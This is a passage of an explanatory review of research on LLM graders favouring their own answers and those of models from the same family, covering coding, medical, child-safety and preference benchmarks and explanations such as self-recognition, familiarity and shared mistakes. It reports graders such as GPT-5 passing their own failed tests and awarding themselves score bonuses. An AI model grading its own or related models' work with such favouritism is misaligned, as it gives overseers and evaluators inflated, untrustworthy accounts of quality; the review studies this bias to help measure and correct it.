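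#### Controlling for difficulty

A strong model's mistakes may simply be harder to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were on programs that the twelve graders found especially difficult to assess, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often the graders were right about them, and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest groups and 7.4 in the next. In the easiest group, GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failed tests.

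The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's model with downloadable weights, was less robust. It was 5.97 overall but only 1.13 in the hardest group, where the confidence interval includes 1.

A stricter comparison uses only tests that two models' programs both failed. On these tests, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to mark its own program as passing as it was Claude Sonnet 4.5's (confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8), and 12.3 times as likely as it was Qwen 3 235B's (confidence interval 6.5 to 39). Each comparison uses fewer than 250 tests.

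Even this doesn't prove that GPT-5 favours programs because it wrote them. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one subtle. GPT-5 may also have misread a problem the same way when writing the program and when grading it. Roytburg and colleagues' control addresses a similar difficulty.

The bias was weaker on IFEval, the benchmark of simple instructions such as a ban on commas. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but Pombal and colleagues consider only two statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 32 failed instructions, 7 of which it wrongly marked as passed, so the data are consistent with anything from half the normal error rate to two and a half times that rate.

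#### Medical criteria

HealthBench has no program to supply the correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five graders, one from each family. They calculated how far each grader's score for a candidate exceeded the score from the vote, then subtracted the grader's average excess over all candidates to correct for its overall strictness. On this measure, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, which could decide the order of leading models. Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of 10.9 points, while no other grader gave it more than 4.9.

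The Llama models showed no sign of favouring themselves. Llama 4 Maverick's bonus for itself was −0.2 points. Llama 4 Scout's was +2.6, but five other graders gave Scout a larger bonus. Both models were also less likely to mark a failed criterion as passed in their own answers than in unrelated models' answers. The ratio of the first rate to the second was clearly above 1 for six of the twelve graders and clearly below 1 for four.

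These figures may understate the bias of OpenAI's models, because GPT-oss-120B was one of the five voters. When Pombal and colleagues left each grader's family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

GPT-5 does not always favour its own family more than other graders favour theirs. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four graders scored simulated conversations about customer complaints, and each gave its own family the largest bonus. GPT-5's bonus was the smallest of the four, and those of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B were the largest. A grader that is fair on one task may therefore be unfair on another.

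### Does a rubric remove the bias?

Breaking a verdict into small, factual questions isn't enough to prevent favouritism. Graders still favoured their own answers on LiveCodeBench, where every criterion had a definite answer. But the format does affect how strong the favouritism is. Pombal and colleagues compared pairwise choices, numeric scores and yes/no criteria on IFEval, using graders with downloadable weights. Self-preference was significantly stronger in pairwise choices than in the other two formats, which were similar to each other. Asking about one criterion at a time led to slightly more self-preference than asking about the whole list.

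Pombal and colleagues suggest that a grader recognises its own answer more easily when another model's answer is shown beside it. A grader's slight bias towards its own answer can also decide a whole pairwise comparison, whereas the same bias might change one verdict in ten on a list of criteria.

Graders saw the same criteria in all these formats, so we can use Ansari and colleagues' rankings without any dimensions to see whether having criteria helps. On those 100 questions, the average self-preference was 1.26 places (confidence interval 1.16 to 1.36), about the same as with the rubric. Seven of the eight graders still clearly favoured their own answers, the exception being Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.16 places.

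Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference, but their test is too narrow to support that conclusion. Their rubric's dimensions were broad, and graders still ranked the answers by overall judgement when they had the rubric. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% with a procedure in which verdicts on the separate dimensions decided the winner.

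The content of the criteria may matter more than their number. Pombal and colleagues analysed 400 HealthBench conversations to see where graders were especially lenient with their own answers. Negative criteria increased the odds of undeserved leniency by 8% more for a grader's own answers than for others', a small effect with a confidence interval of 1 to 16%. In conversations about emergency referrals, the increase was about 115%, with an interval of 18 to 292%. For communication, the odds were 6.5 times as high, but the interval is 1.1 to 38.

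Such errors can have a large effect on the score. In the haemophilia example, a grader that overlooked its own answer's failure to advise calling for emergency help would give that answer 10 points too many.

Removing the criteria that graders disagree on also reduced self-preference on IFEval. On a medical benchmark, though, those criteria could be the ones that separate good answers from excellent ones.

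When Pombal and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort to low, medium or high instead of leaving it at the default, it made fewer mistakes on IFEval, but a larger share of them favoured its own answers. Its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and its ratio rose from 0.98 to between 1.55 and 1.63.

### Studies that found little or no bias

A study that finds no significant self-preference may still have missed a moderate effect. The size of the effect it could have missed depends on the number of items and on how well the comparison separates self-preference from the grader's strictness.

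In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models defend their own text against corrections. They collected 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction and paired each with an edit that a program had confirmed as a valid fix. The model that wrote each draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation.

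Models rejected 15.3% of the fixes to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). If models defended their own writing, they would reject more of the fixes to it than other models do. When models did reject a fix to their own draft, they almost always gave a specific objection, for example that adding a required name spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme.

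Taken at face value, the interval rules out a self-preference of more than 2.7 points. But the comparison models were not equally strict, and a strict one can hide a model's reluctance to accept corrections to its own drafts. The comparison models rejected 8.8% of the fixes to GPT-4o mini's drafts and 43.6% of the fixes to Llama 3.3 70B's, while the models that wrote the drafts each rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the fixes to their own.

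Guey and Bougault therefore say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, nearly as large as the author models' whole rejection rate. They also used older, mid-range models, because frontier models break too few of these instructions. And accepting a small correction is a different task from ranking one's own answer against a rival's.

Chae and colleagues' null result is also less precise than it first appears. Their graders marked each selection of story ingredients on originality, coherence, how much the ingredients depended on each other, and whether the story would be worth telling. Without the two graders that gave similar marks to almost everything, the only significant effect was on originality, where graders marked their own selections 0.13 points lower. That effect disappeared when Chae and colleagues kept all ten graders and let the bias vary between them.

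The confidence interval for the eight graders' average self-preference is −0.05 to 0.06 points, calculated on the assumption that every grader has the same bias. When the bias is allowed to vary between graders, the average is 0.18 points and the interval is −0.08 to 0.44. The results therefore don't rule out an average self-preference of up to 0.44 points on the 7-point scale. Individual graders' biases could be larger, since the standard deviation between graders was 0.41 points.

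That range includes an effect as large as the one Ansari and colleagues found. Their average bonus of 0.17 points on a 0-to-5 scale corresponds to about 0.20 points on a 1-to-7 scale, close to Chae and colleagues' estimate of 0.18. The two studies seem to disagree mainly because only one has enough data to distinguish an effect of this size from zero.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 valid choices from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the model descriptions, so Żatuchin could check whether each favoured its own. After adjusting for how much all five favoured each model's writing, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often, with an interval of −0.8 to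 4.6.

The analysis had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.4 points, so it could have missed a bias of two or three points. For films alone the estimate was 5.4 points, but an effect would have had to be 8.5 points to have the same chance of detection. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study compared their descriptions with a human's rather than another model's. Żatuchin also declares a commercial interest, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

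The five models did share a strong preference for model-written text, whichever model wrote it. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human ratings to adjust for real differences in quality between answers from Sarvam-M, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The extra credit graders gave their own family's answers was then close to zero, at +0.028 standard deviations for Sarvam, −0.035 for Qwen and −0.008 for Llama. Judging by the reported p-values, the test could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations for Sarvam and about 0.2 for the other two. In Ansari and colleagues' consultations, graders gave their own conversations a bonus of 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations. The test would probably have detected a bias that large for Sarvam, but less certainly for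 Qwen and Llama.

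## Favouring other models of the same family

Family preference is the credit a grader gives other models in its family beyond what their answers deserve. A ninth model that grades the statin answers cannot favour its own, because it wrote none of them, but if it comes from OpenAI, it could still favour those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. When the grader isn't a candidate, family preference is the only favouritism that same-family exclusion can prevent.

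Measuring family preference requires leaving out the grader's own answers. Suppose a grader adds 6 points to its own answers and none to those of the only other model in its family. The family appears to gain 3 points on average, although the other model gains nothing. This is why the family figure of 1.27 places from Ansari and colleagues cannot show family preference on its own.

Some results that look like family preference are self-preference. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted half of the last message in 50 medical conversations and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reply. The same four models then judged whether each reply dealt properly with the missing information. GPT-5.5 failed 14% of its own replies, while the other three failed an average of 30% of them. After a correction for each grader's strictness, the graders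 as a group still favoured replies from their own developer (p = 0.04). But each developer had only one model in the test, so the only replies from a grader's own developer were the grader's own.

### Four families judging each other

Awuni and colleagues ran the most direct test. Graders from four model families compared answers from those families, seeing each pair in both orders. An answer earned one point for winning both times, and each answer earned half a point if the winner changed. Every pair was worth exactly one point, so no grader could be strict or lenient overall.

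The scores can also be used to test whether graders favour their own families. If graders treated all families alike, the shares of points they gave their own families would average exactly 50%, however much the families differed in quality. The actual average was 55.1%.

| Family | Share from its own family's grader | Average share from the other three graders | Lift in points (95% interval) | Own family's share minus other families' share, same grader |
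|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) | +5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) | +16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) | +5.6 |

In the last column, where an evaluator looks at only one grader's verdicts, Qwen seems very biased because its answers were the best of the four, and Yi seems fair because its answers were the weakest. The lift avoids this problem by comparing different graders on the same answers. It averaged 6.7 points (interval 5.3 to 8.4).

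The lift is somewhat larger than the bias because a grader that gives its own family extra points takes them from the other families, which lowers the shares used for comparison. Relative to a neutral set of graders, families gained about 5 points on average from their own graders, though Llama gained only about 2.5.

More than half of the pairs gave no evidence of preference, because the grader changed its choice when the order changed. On the remaining pairs, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a better estimate, because these pairs are a selected group and come disproportionately from the more consistent graders, such as Qwen.

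#### The check against human verdicts

Awuni and colleagues also had three people judge 400 of the pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. They excluded one annotator under rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Adding these human verdicts to a statistical model of the graders' choices did not weaken the family effect. Its coefficient was 0.370 before and 0.382 after, so sharing a family with the grader raised an answer's odds of winning by about 45%.

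This check was almost certain to succeed because all four graders judged every pair. If people preferred a Qwen answer to a Yi answer, the Qwen grader shared a family with the better answer and the Yi grader with the worse one. Across the four graders, sharing a family with an answer is therefore uncorrelated with its quality as judged by people, so adjusting for quality cannot explain the effect away. A more informative check would be whether graders agree with people less often when one of the answers comes from their own model family.

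#### Who wrote the answers

Awuni and colleagues report that no grader judged its own answers. But each family had a large and a small grader, and both judged the same fixed set of answers in separate runs. Unless another model wrote those answers, one of the two graders was judging its own work. Awuni and colleagues do not state which model wrote the answers.

The lift was 6.7 points with the large graders and 4.6 with the small ones. If one of these figures includes self-preference, the other is still evidence of family preference, so the conclusion hardly changes.

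#### Effects on the outcome

Awuni and colleagues also measured how much the choice of graders changes the winners, using the combined verdict of all four families as a reference. When one grader on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from the reference (interval 16.4 to 20.8%).

Favouritism probably explains only part of this difference, because any change of graders alters some verdicts. A panel of Gemma alone differed from the reference in 58.3% of comparisons, largely because Gemma often chose the first answer. Isolating the effect of family would require the rate of disagreement with the reference for panels of equal size whose graders come from different families than the candidates.

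All 72 variants of the analysis gave a positive lift, but its size varied from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and removing the Qwen grader reduced the main estimate to 3.7 points. The study covers only 2024 models with downloadable weights, answering general questions in English. It therefore leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude, which evaluators use most.

### Adjusting for human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues did test GPT and Claude, in versions from 2023 and 2024. Nine models from four families answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers, and three people scored each answer with the same rubric. A regression then predicted each grader's score:

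**G = α + δ + β × H + γ × own + λ × relative + η + ε**

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | The grader's score for an answer on one dimension, such as helpfulness |
| H | The average human score for the same answer and dimension |
| α | A starting level common to all graders |
| δ | How lenient or strict this grader is with everyone |
| β | How much the grader's score rises when the human score rises by one |
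| γ | Self-preference; "own" is 1 for the grader's own answers and 0 for all others |
| λ | Family preference; "relative" is 1 for other models of the grader's family and 0 for all others, including the grader itself |
| η | A shift for the dimension |
| ε | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained |

For example, let α, δ and η be zero, β be 0.8, γ be 0.25 and λ be 0.10. People score three answers 0.5 each. The grader gives 0.40 to the unrelated model's answer, 0.50 to the relative's and 0.65 to its own. Because "relative" is 0 for the grader's own answers, self-preference cannot inflate λ.

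The estimated family preference, λ, was positive for the GPT and Claude families, while the Llama and Mistral families showed none. The effects were small on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, but they could still change a ranking. A gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about as large as the self-preference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured.

A bias shared by all graders can look like family preference in the regression. If every grader rated GPT's style more highly than people do, GPT graders would score other GPT models higher than the human scores predict, and λ would be positive for GPT even if Claude graders overrated the same answers just as much. Noise in the human scores creates a similar problem, because the regression then adjusts for only part of the real difference in quality. All three human raters gave the same score 81% of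 the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28, partly because nearly all the scores were high.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues ran a check that partly addresses both problems. They replaced the human scores with the average scores from another family, whose graders would share any general preference for GPT's style. Family preference remained substantial for GPT and Claude. It also remained positive after they removed the two weakest models' answers and when they adjusted for length. A shared stylistic preference is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

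### Newer models in medicine and child safety

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* covers newer closed models. The questions came from flashcards for German medical students, with one missing term to fill in. Nine graders marked the answers of five models as correct or incorrect. For each answer, the study compared a grader's verdict with the average verdict of graders from other families.

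Six combinations paired a grader with another model of its own family. In five of them, the grader accepted the other model's answers more often than unrelated graders did, by 4.0 to 11.5 percentage points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers less often than unrelated graders did, by 6.2 points. The confidence intervals for all six differences excluded zero.

Differences in how strict the graders are could explain much of this. The bias measure does not correct for strictness or use physicians' labels of the same answers, so a generally lenient grader would seem to favour its relatives. The two Gemini results suggest that this happened. Gemini 3 Flash accepted at least 4.0 points more of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers than unrelated graders did, so it and Flash-Lite differed by at least 10 points on the same model's answers. Family preference alone cannot explain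 that gap, because both graders belong to the same family.

A better test could use the physicians' labels to count how often each grader accepts answers that physicians marked as incorrect, separately for related and unrelated models. High overall accuracy would not replace this test. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as an individual physician did (a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709), yet it was among the graders that accepted more of a related model's answers.

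#### A panel dominated by one grader

A grader's leniency towards models of its own family matters more when the verdict depends heavily on that grader. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models respond safely to 500 prompts involving risks to children, such as grooming or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (seriously harmful). Opus's grade made up 70% of the panel's score, GPT's 25% and Gemini's 5%, and a response failed if it scored 1.7 or above.

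These weights let Opus decide most cases. A response fails if Opus gives it a 2 and the other two graders give it a 1, because 0.7 × 2 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.7, but it passes with a score of 1.6 if Opus gives it a 1 and the other two give it a 3. One point of leniency from Opus towards Claude Fable 5 could therefore turn a failure into a pass.

The two Claude models had the lowest failure rates, at 2.3% for Fable 5 and 7.0% for Opus itself. GPT-5.5 came next with 21.7%, and GPT-5.4 was last with 58.0%. The Claude models may have been safer, but lenient grading by Opus would also lower their failure rates.

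Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best agreement with human labels. When the panel passed one response and failed another to the same prompt, people preferred the passing response 89.3% of the time. This supports the panel's verdicts in general, but not its treatment of Claude's responses.

### Where a family ends

Two models of different sizes from the same release are the clearest case of a family, since the developer usually trains them in similar ways. Even then, the larger model does not always favour the smaller one. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B compare feedback on short stories, much of it written by models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the same three releases.

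On story feedback, Gemma gave its small relative a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other two graders did, and Llama gave its own relative one 2.6 points higher. Qwen gave its relative a win rate 2.8 points lower. Awuni and colleagues used the same three large models as graders and also compared different graders' verdicts on the same answers, but they found that Qwen favoured its relative by 7.6 points on general questions. The story figures have no confidence intervals, so the true difference between Qwen's two results may be smaller.

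A grader's model family was also a poor predictor of which models it favoured. The Qwen grader favoured the small Llama model's feedback by 2.4 points more than the other graders did on average, and the Llama grader favoured it by 2.6 points more.

A developer may change its training data and methods between generations of models that share a name. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of both Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 2, which was about a year older than the grader. The German clinical study found positive differences when GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano graded GPT-5 Nano, though the same doubt about severity applies. Neither study compares models several years apart, so there is little basis for assuming that a current GPT grader would favour GPT-3.5.

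An open model that another company has fine-tuned is harder to classify. If a company fine-tunes Llama and sells the result under its own name, the model has a new developer but keeps most of what it learned as Llama. An evaluator worried about favouritism should probably count it as a Llama model, at least if the fine-tuning was light. Extensive training on another family's answers might make it resemble that family instead.

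Stahl and colleagues come closest to testing this case, because they trained the small models further with reinforcement learning, using scores based on human ratings. However, their figures for family preference do not separate the original models from the retrained ones, so it is unclear whether the training made a large model from the same family favour the small ones less.

One developer can also have several lines of models. The German clinical study treats Google's Gemini and Gemma as separate families, so Gemma graders help set the supposedly neutral standard for Gemini's answers. If Google's two lines favour each other, that standard is too generous and the study underestimates family preference. Pombal and colleagues instead counted OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss as one family.

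### A negative result for one pair of models

Żatuchin, whose reanalysis of 21,828 choices found no clear self-preference, also looked for family preference. Of the five models that chose between human-written and model-written descriptions, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same developer. Żatuchin estimated the overall appeal of each model's text to the five choosers and each chooser's general tendency to pick model-written text, then checked whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text more often than these two factors predicted.

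They chose it less often, by 1.2 percentage points for products, 1.6 for research papers and 3.9 for films. The combined estimate was −2.2 points (p = 0.72), which is consistent with no effect.

The study was much better at detecting self-preference than family preference. It had a 97% chance of detecting a self-preference of 5 points, because each of the five models judged its own text in all three datasets, giving 15 results. The family estimate is based on only six results, all from the same two models, and the variation Żatuchin reports suggests a standard error of roughly 2.3 points. A lift as large as Awuni and colleagues' 6.7 points would therefore be unlikely for this pair, but a lift of about 2 points could not be ruled out.

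Even this may be too confident, because one of the six results was unstable. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film descriptions, it chose them over the human ones 54%, 66% and 70% of the time in three runs with the same prompts. GPT-3.5 also often failed to give a valid choice. Żatuchin concludes that the data are not enough to confirm or rule out a family effect of the size found elsewhere. His business interest in the question is another reason for caution, though he used public data that others can check.

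Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 answered questions using one retrieved passage and one written by a model. The models favoured passages from other models in their family by 16.3 points more than expected, compared with 20.3 points for their own passages. The family effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), with only two families in the experiment. Related models may also tend to give the same answers, in which case they would favour passages that support those answers, whoever wrote them.

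### Why the studies disagree

The age of the models does not explain the disagreement. Awuni and colleagues, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Stahl and colleagues and Żatuchin all tested models from 2024 or earlier, and their results range from clearly positive to slightly negative. The newer models in the German clinical study gave mostly positive results, but the study did not correct for severity.

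The kind of texts being compared may matter more. In Żatuchin's data, one of the two texts always came from a person, and all five models strongly preferred model-written text, so a small preference for a model of the same family would rarely change the choice. Awuni and colleagues had graders choose between two models' answers. Neither answer has the advantage of being the only model-written one, so a slight preference can decide the winner. Leaderboards also compare models with each other, which makes this result more relevant to evaluators than Żatuchin's.

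The lift also varies by family. Llama's was the smallest in Awuni and colleagues' study, small for story feedback, and absent in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression. The evidence for GPT is less consistent. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' estimate was positive, while Żatuchin's, based on a single pair of GPT models, was slightly negative.

Qwen's family preference changes sign between general questions and story feedback, which suggests that the preference also depends on the task. An evaluator therefore cannot correct the scores that a current GPT or Claude grader gives its relatives by subtracting the 6.7-point average found in four older open families. The most relevant evidence for current closed models is the rough, indirect estimate of 1.16 places for a relative's answer, derived earlier from Ansari and colleagues' published averages.

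## Shared training data and other explanations

Graders could favour their own family for several reasons, and the reason determines which other models they favour. If a grader favours only text it recognises as its own, a ninth model from OpenAI has little reason to favour GPT-5.6 Sol's answer to the statin question. If it favours whatever resembles the data it learned from, it might favour Sol and also another company's model trained on GPT answers. Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

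| Explanation | Answers that should get extra credit | What should remove the extra credit |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the grader identifies the text as its own | Its own, and any it mistakes for its own | Disguising the author |
| Familiarity: the grader prefers text it finds easy to predict | Predictable text, whoever wrote it | Comparing equally predictable answers |
| Shared mistakes: the grader has the same false beliefs as the candidate | Wrong answers that the grader would also give | Giving the grader the correct answer |
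| Shared training: the grader and the candidate learned similar tastes from similar data | Answers from similarly trained models, whoever developed them | Training the candidate on different data |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Similar training data could make a candidate's text easier for the grader to predict and also give both models the same false beliefs, so evidence for familiarity or shared mistakes is not evidence against shared training data.

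### Recognition

The best-known evidence that models recognise their own writing comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised news articles, then saw one of their own summaries next to one by a person or another model. In separate requests, each model chose the better summary and tried to identify the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models.

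Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further, using 500 articles, to pick out their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate. Across the resulting models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with the ability to recognise their own text.

As a control, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels. These models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference, which they take as a sign that fine-tuning did not create the link artificially. But every task had the same format, with two summaries and a reply of "1" or "2", so a model trained on one question may keep choosing by the same feature when asked another. For example, a model trained to pick out its own summary may still pick it when asked which is better, even if recognition plays no part in ordinary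 grading. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial, and they did not check the summaries' quality against human labels.

Later studies cast doubt on whether models recognise their own text. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues had models write questions whose answers might reveal their author. None of the ten models they tested consistently recognised its own answers. The models seemed to choose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it.

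In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which of the ten had written a text. The models were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as random guessing. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' explanations often linked good writing to these two families.

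Choosing one author out of ten is harder than choosing between two texts, so these results do not directly contradict the 73.5% figure. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the research as mixed, with some models scoring clearly above chance in one earlier test.

Pombal and colleagues found a link between graders recognising their own answers and favouring them, in a study of nine graders with downloadable weights. They asked each grader whether it had written each answer, then calculated its self-preference ratio separately for the answers it identified as its own and those it did not. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the graders correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they failed to recognise. The gap was much smaller on the simple instructions of IFEval, where the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09.

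This evidence for recognition may be weaker than it looks, because graders may claim programs as their own when the programs look good, and they are also likely to miss failed tests in such programs. One could separate the two explanations by checking whether graders are equally lenient with other models' programs that they wrongly claim as their own.

Showing graders the name of each answer's author weakened the bias by about 8%, but it should have strengthened the bias if recognition were the cause. Ansari and colleagues therefore think that graders respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning. This test cannot rule out recognition completely, because names add little if a grader has already recognised its own answer.

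In the story-ingredient test by Chae and colleagues, labelling a selection "your own selection" raised its marks compared with no label, and labelling it "another language model" lowered them. Without labels, graders showed no clear self-preference on average, even though each model's selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. So believing that it wrote an answer can bias a grader, but there is little evidence that graders form this belief without being told who wrote the answer.

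### Familiarity

A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and choosing among the likely ones. It can also read a finished text and calculate how probable each token was. Perplexity summarises these probabilities:

**perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of the token probabilities**

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. It is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 (the cube root of 1/64), so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because the model generated it by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability.

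Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether this could explain self-preference. They had eight models from 2023 judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people had already voted. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest of the eight. Some of the gap may exist because the pairs differed in difficulty. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and the exceptions may have been close and so harder to judge.

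Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six open models they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For these four, it made little difference whether the grader had written the more predictable answer. They conclude that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text. They could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, so they did not test this explanation on it.

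#### Predictability within a family

Familiarity could also explain family preference, if models can predict text from related models more easily. Awuni and colleagues measured this in their comparison of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models. For each answer, they calculated the average log probability that the grader gave to the tokens in the first 400 characters. The average was −0.69 for answers from the grader's own family and −1.38 for others, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

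They then added this predictability to a statistical model of the graders' choices that already accounted for quality, style and length. The coefficient for sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Coming from the grader's family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before the adjustment and 12% after it. The remaining effect was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Shared training could make a related model's answers both easier to predict and more appealing to the grader, so predictability could account for much of the coefficient without causing any of the preference. Predictability may also reflect qualities that the grader has good reason to value, such as clear wording. And in this kind of regression, adding a variable can change another variable's coefficient even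 if the added variable does not explain the effect.

The figure may also partly reflect self-preference. As the previous section noted, some graders may have judged their own answers, which would be especially easy for them to predict.

A direct test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. For example, an evaluator could write several versions of the same medical advice, have experts confirm that they are equally good, and check whether each grader gives its highest score to the version it can predict most easily. This is difficult because rewording an answer can also change how clear it is.

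Pombal and colleagues sorted all answers into four groups by how predictable each grader found them, so that they could compare answers of similar predictability. In the most predictable group, the average self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48 (interval 1.10 to 2.61). If predictability fully explained self-preference, the ratio should have been close to 1. But the groups were broad, and a grader's own programs may still have been the most predictable in their group. On HealthBench and IFEval, the ratios were 1.03 and 0.94, so little self-preference remained to be explained.

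### Shared mistakes

A grader without an answer key has to work out the answer itself before it can mark anyone else's. Suppose the question is how much syrup to give a 20 kg child who needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, when 5 ml of syrup contains 120 mg. The child needs 300 mg, so the answer is 12.5 ml. If the grader misreads 120 mg as 100 mg, it gets 15 ml. It will then mark 12.5 ml as wrong and accept 15 ml from any candidate that made the same mistake, even if it doesn't recognise the candidate or favour its style.

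Mistakes of this kind can even reverse a ranking. In this invented example, a grader knows the correct answer to 70 of 100 questions and marks an answer as correct only if it matches its own:

| | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the grader accepts | 60 | 65 |
| Correct answers that the grader rejects | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that match the grader's | 15 | 5 |
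| True score | 60 | 85 |
| Grader's score | 75 | 70 |

A weaker candidate can beat a stronger one because it shares more of the grader's mistakes and the grader fails to identify where the stronger one is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when it used each model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

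#### Measuring similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether graders generally favour models that make similar mistakes. Nine graders marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which allowed the team to measure how similar each grader was to each candidate:

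**similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

Like Cohen's kappa, this measure corrects agreement for chance. Chance agreement is how often two models with their accuracies would choose the same option if their errors were independent. Without the correction, two accurate models would look similar just because both are usually right.

For example, if two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and every question has five options, they will both be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions by chance. Both will be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and with four wrong options to choose from, they will pick the same one in a quarter of those cases, or 4% of all questions. The expected agreement is therefore 40%. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.5.

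The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives every option, not just the option it chooses. Two models that give the correct option 51% and 49% then count as nearly identical, even if only one chooses it. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, because they do not suggest the same misunderstanding.

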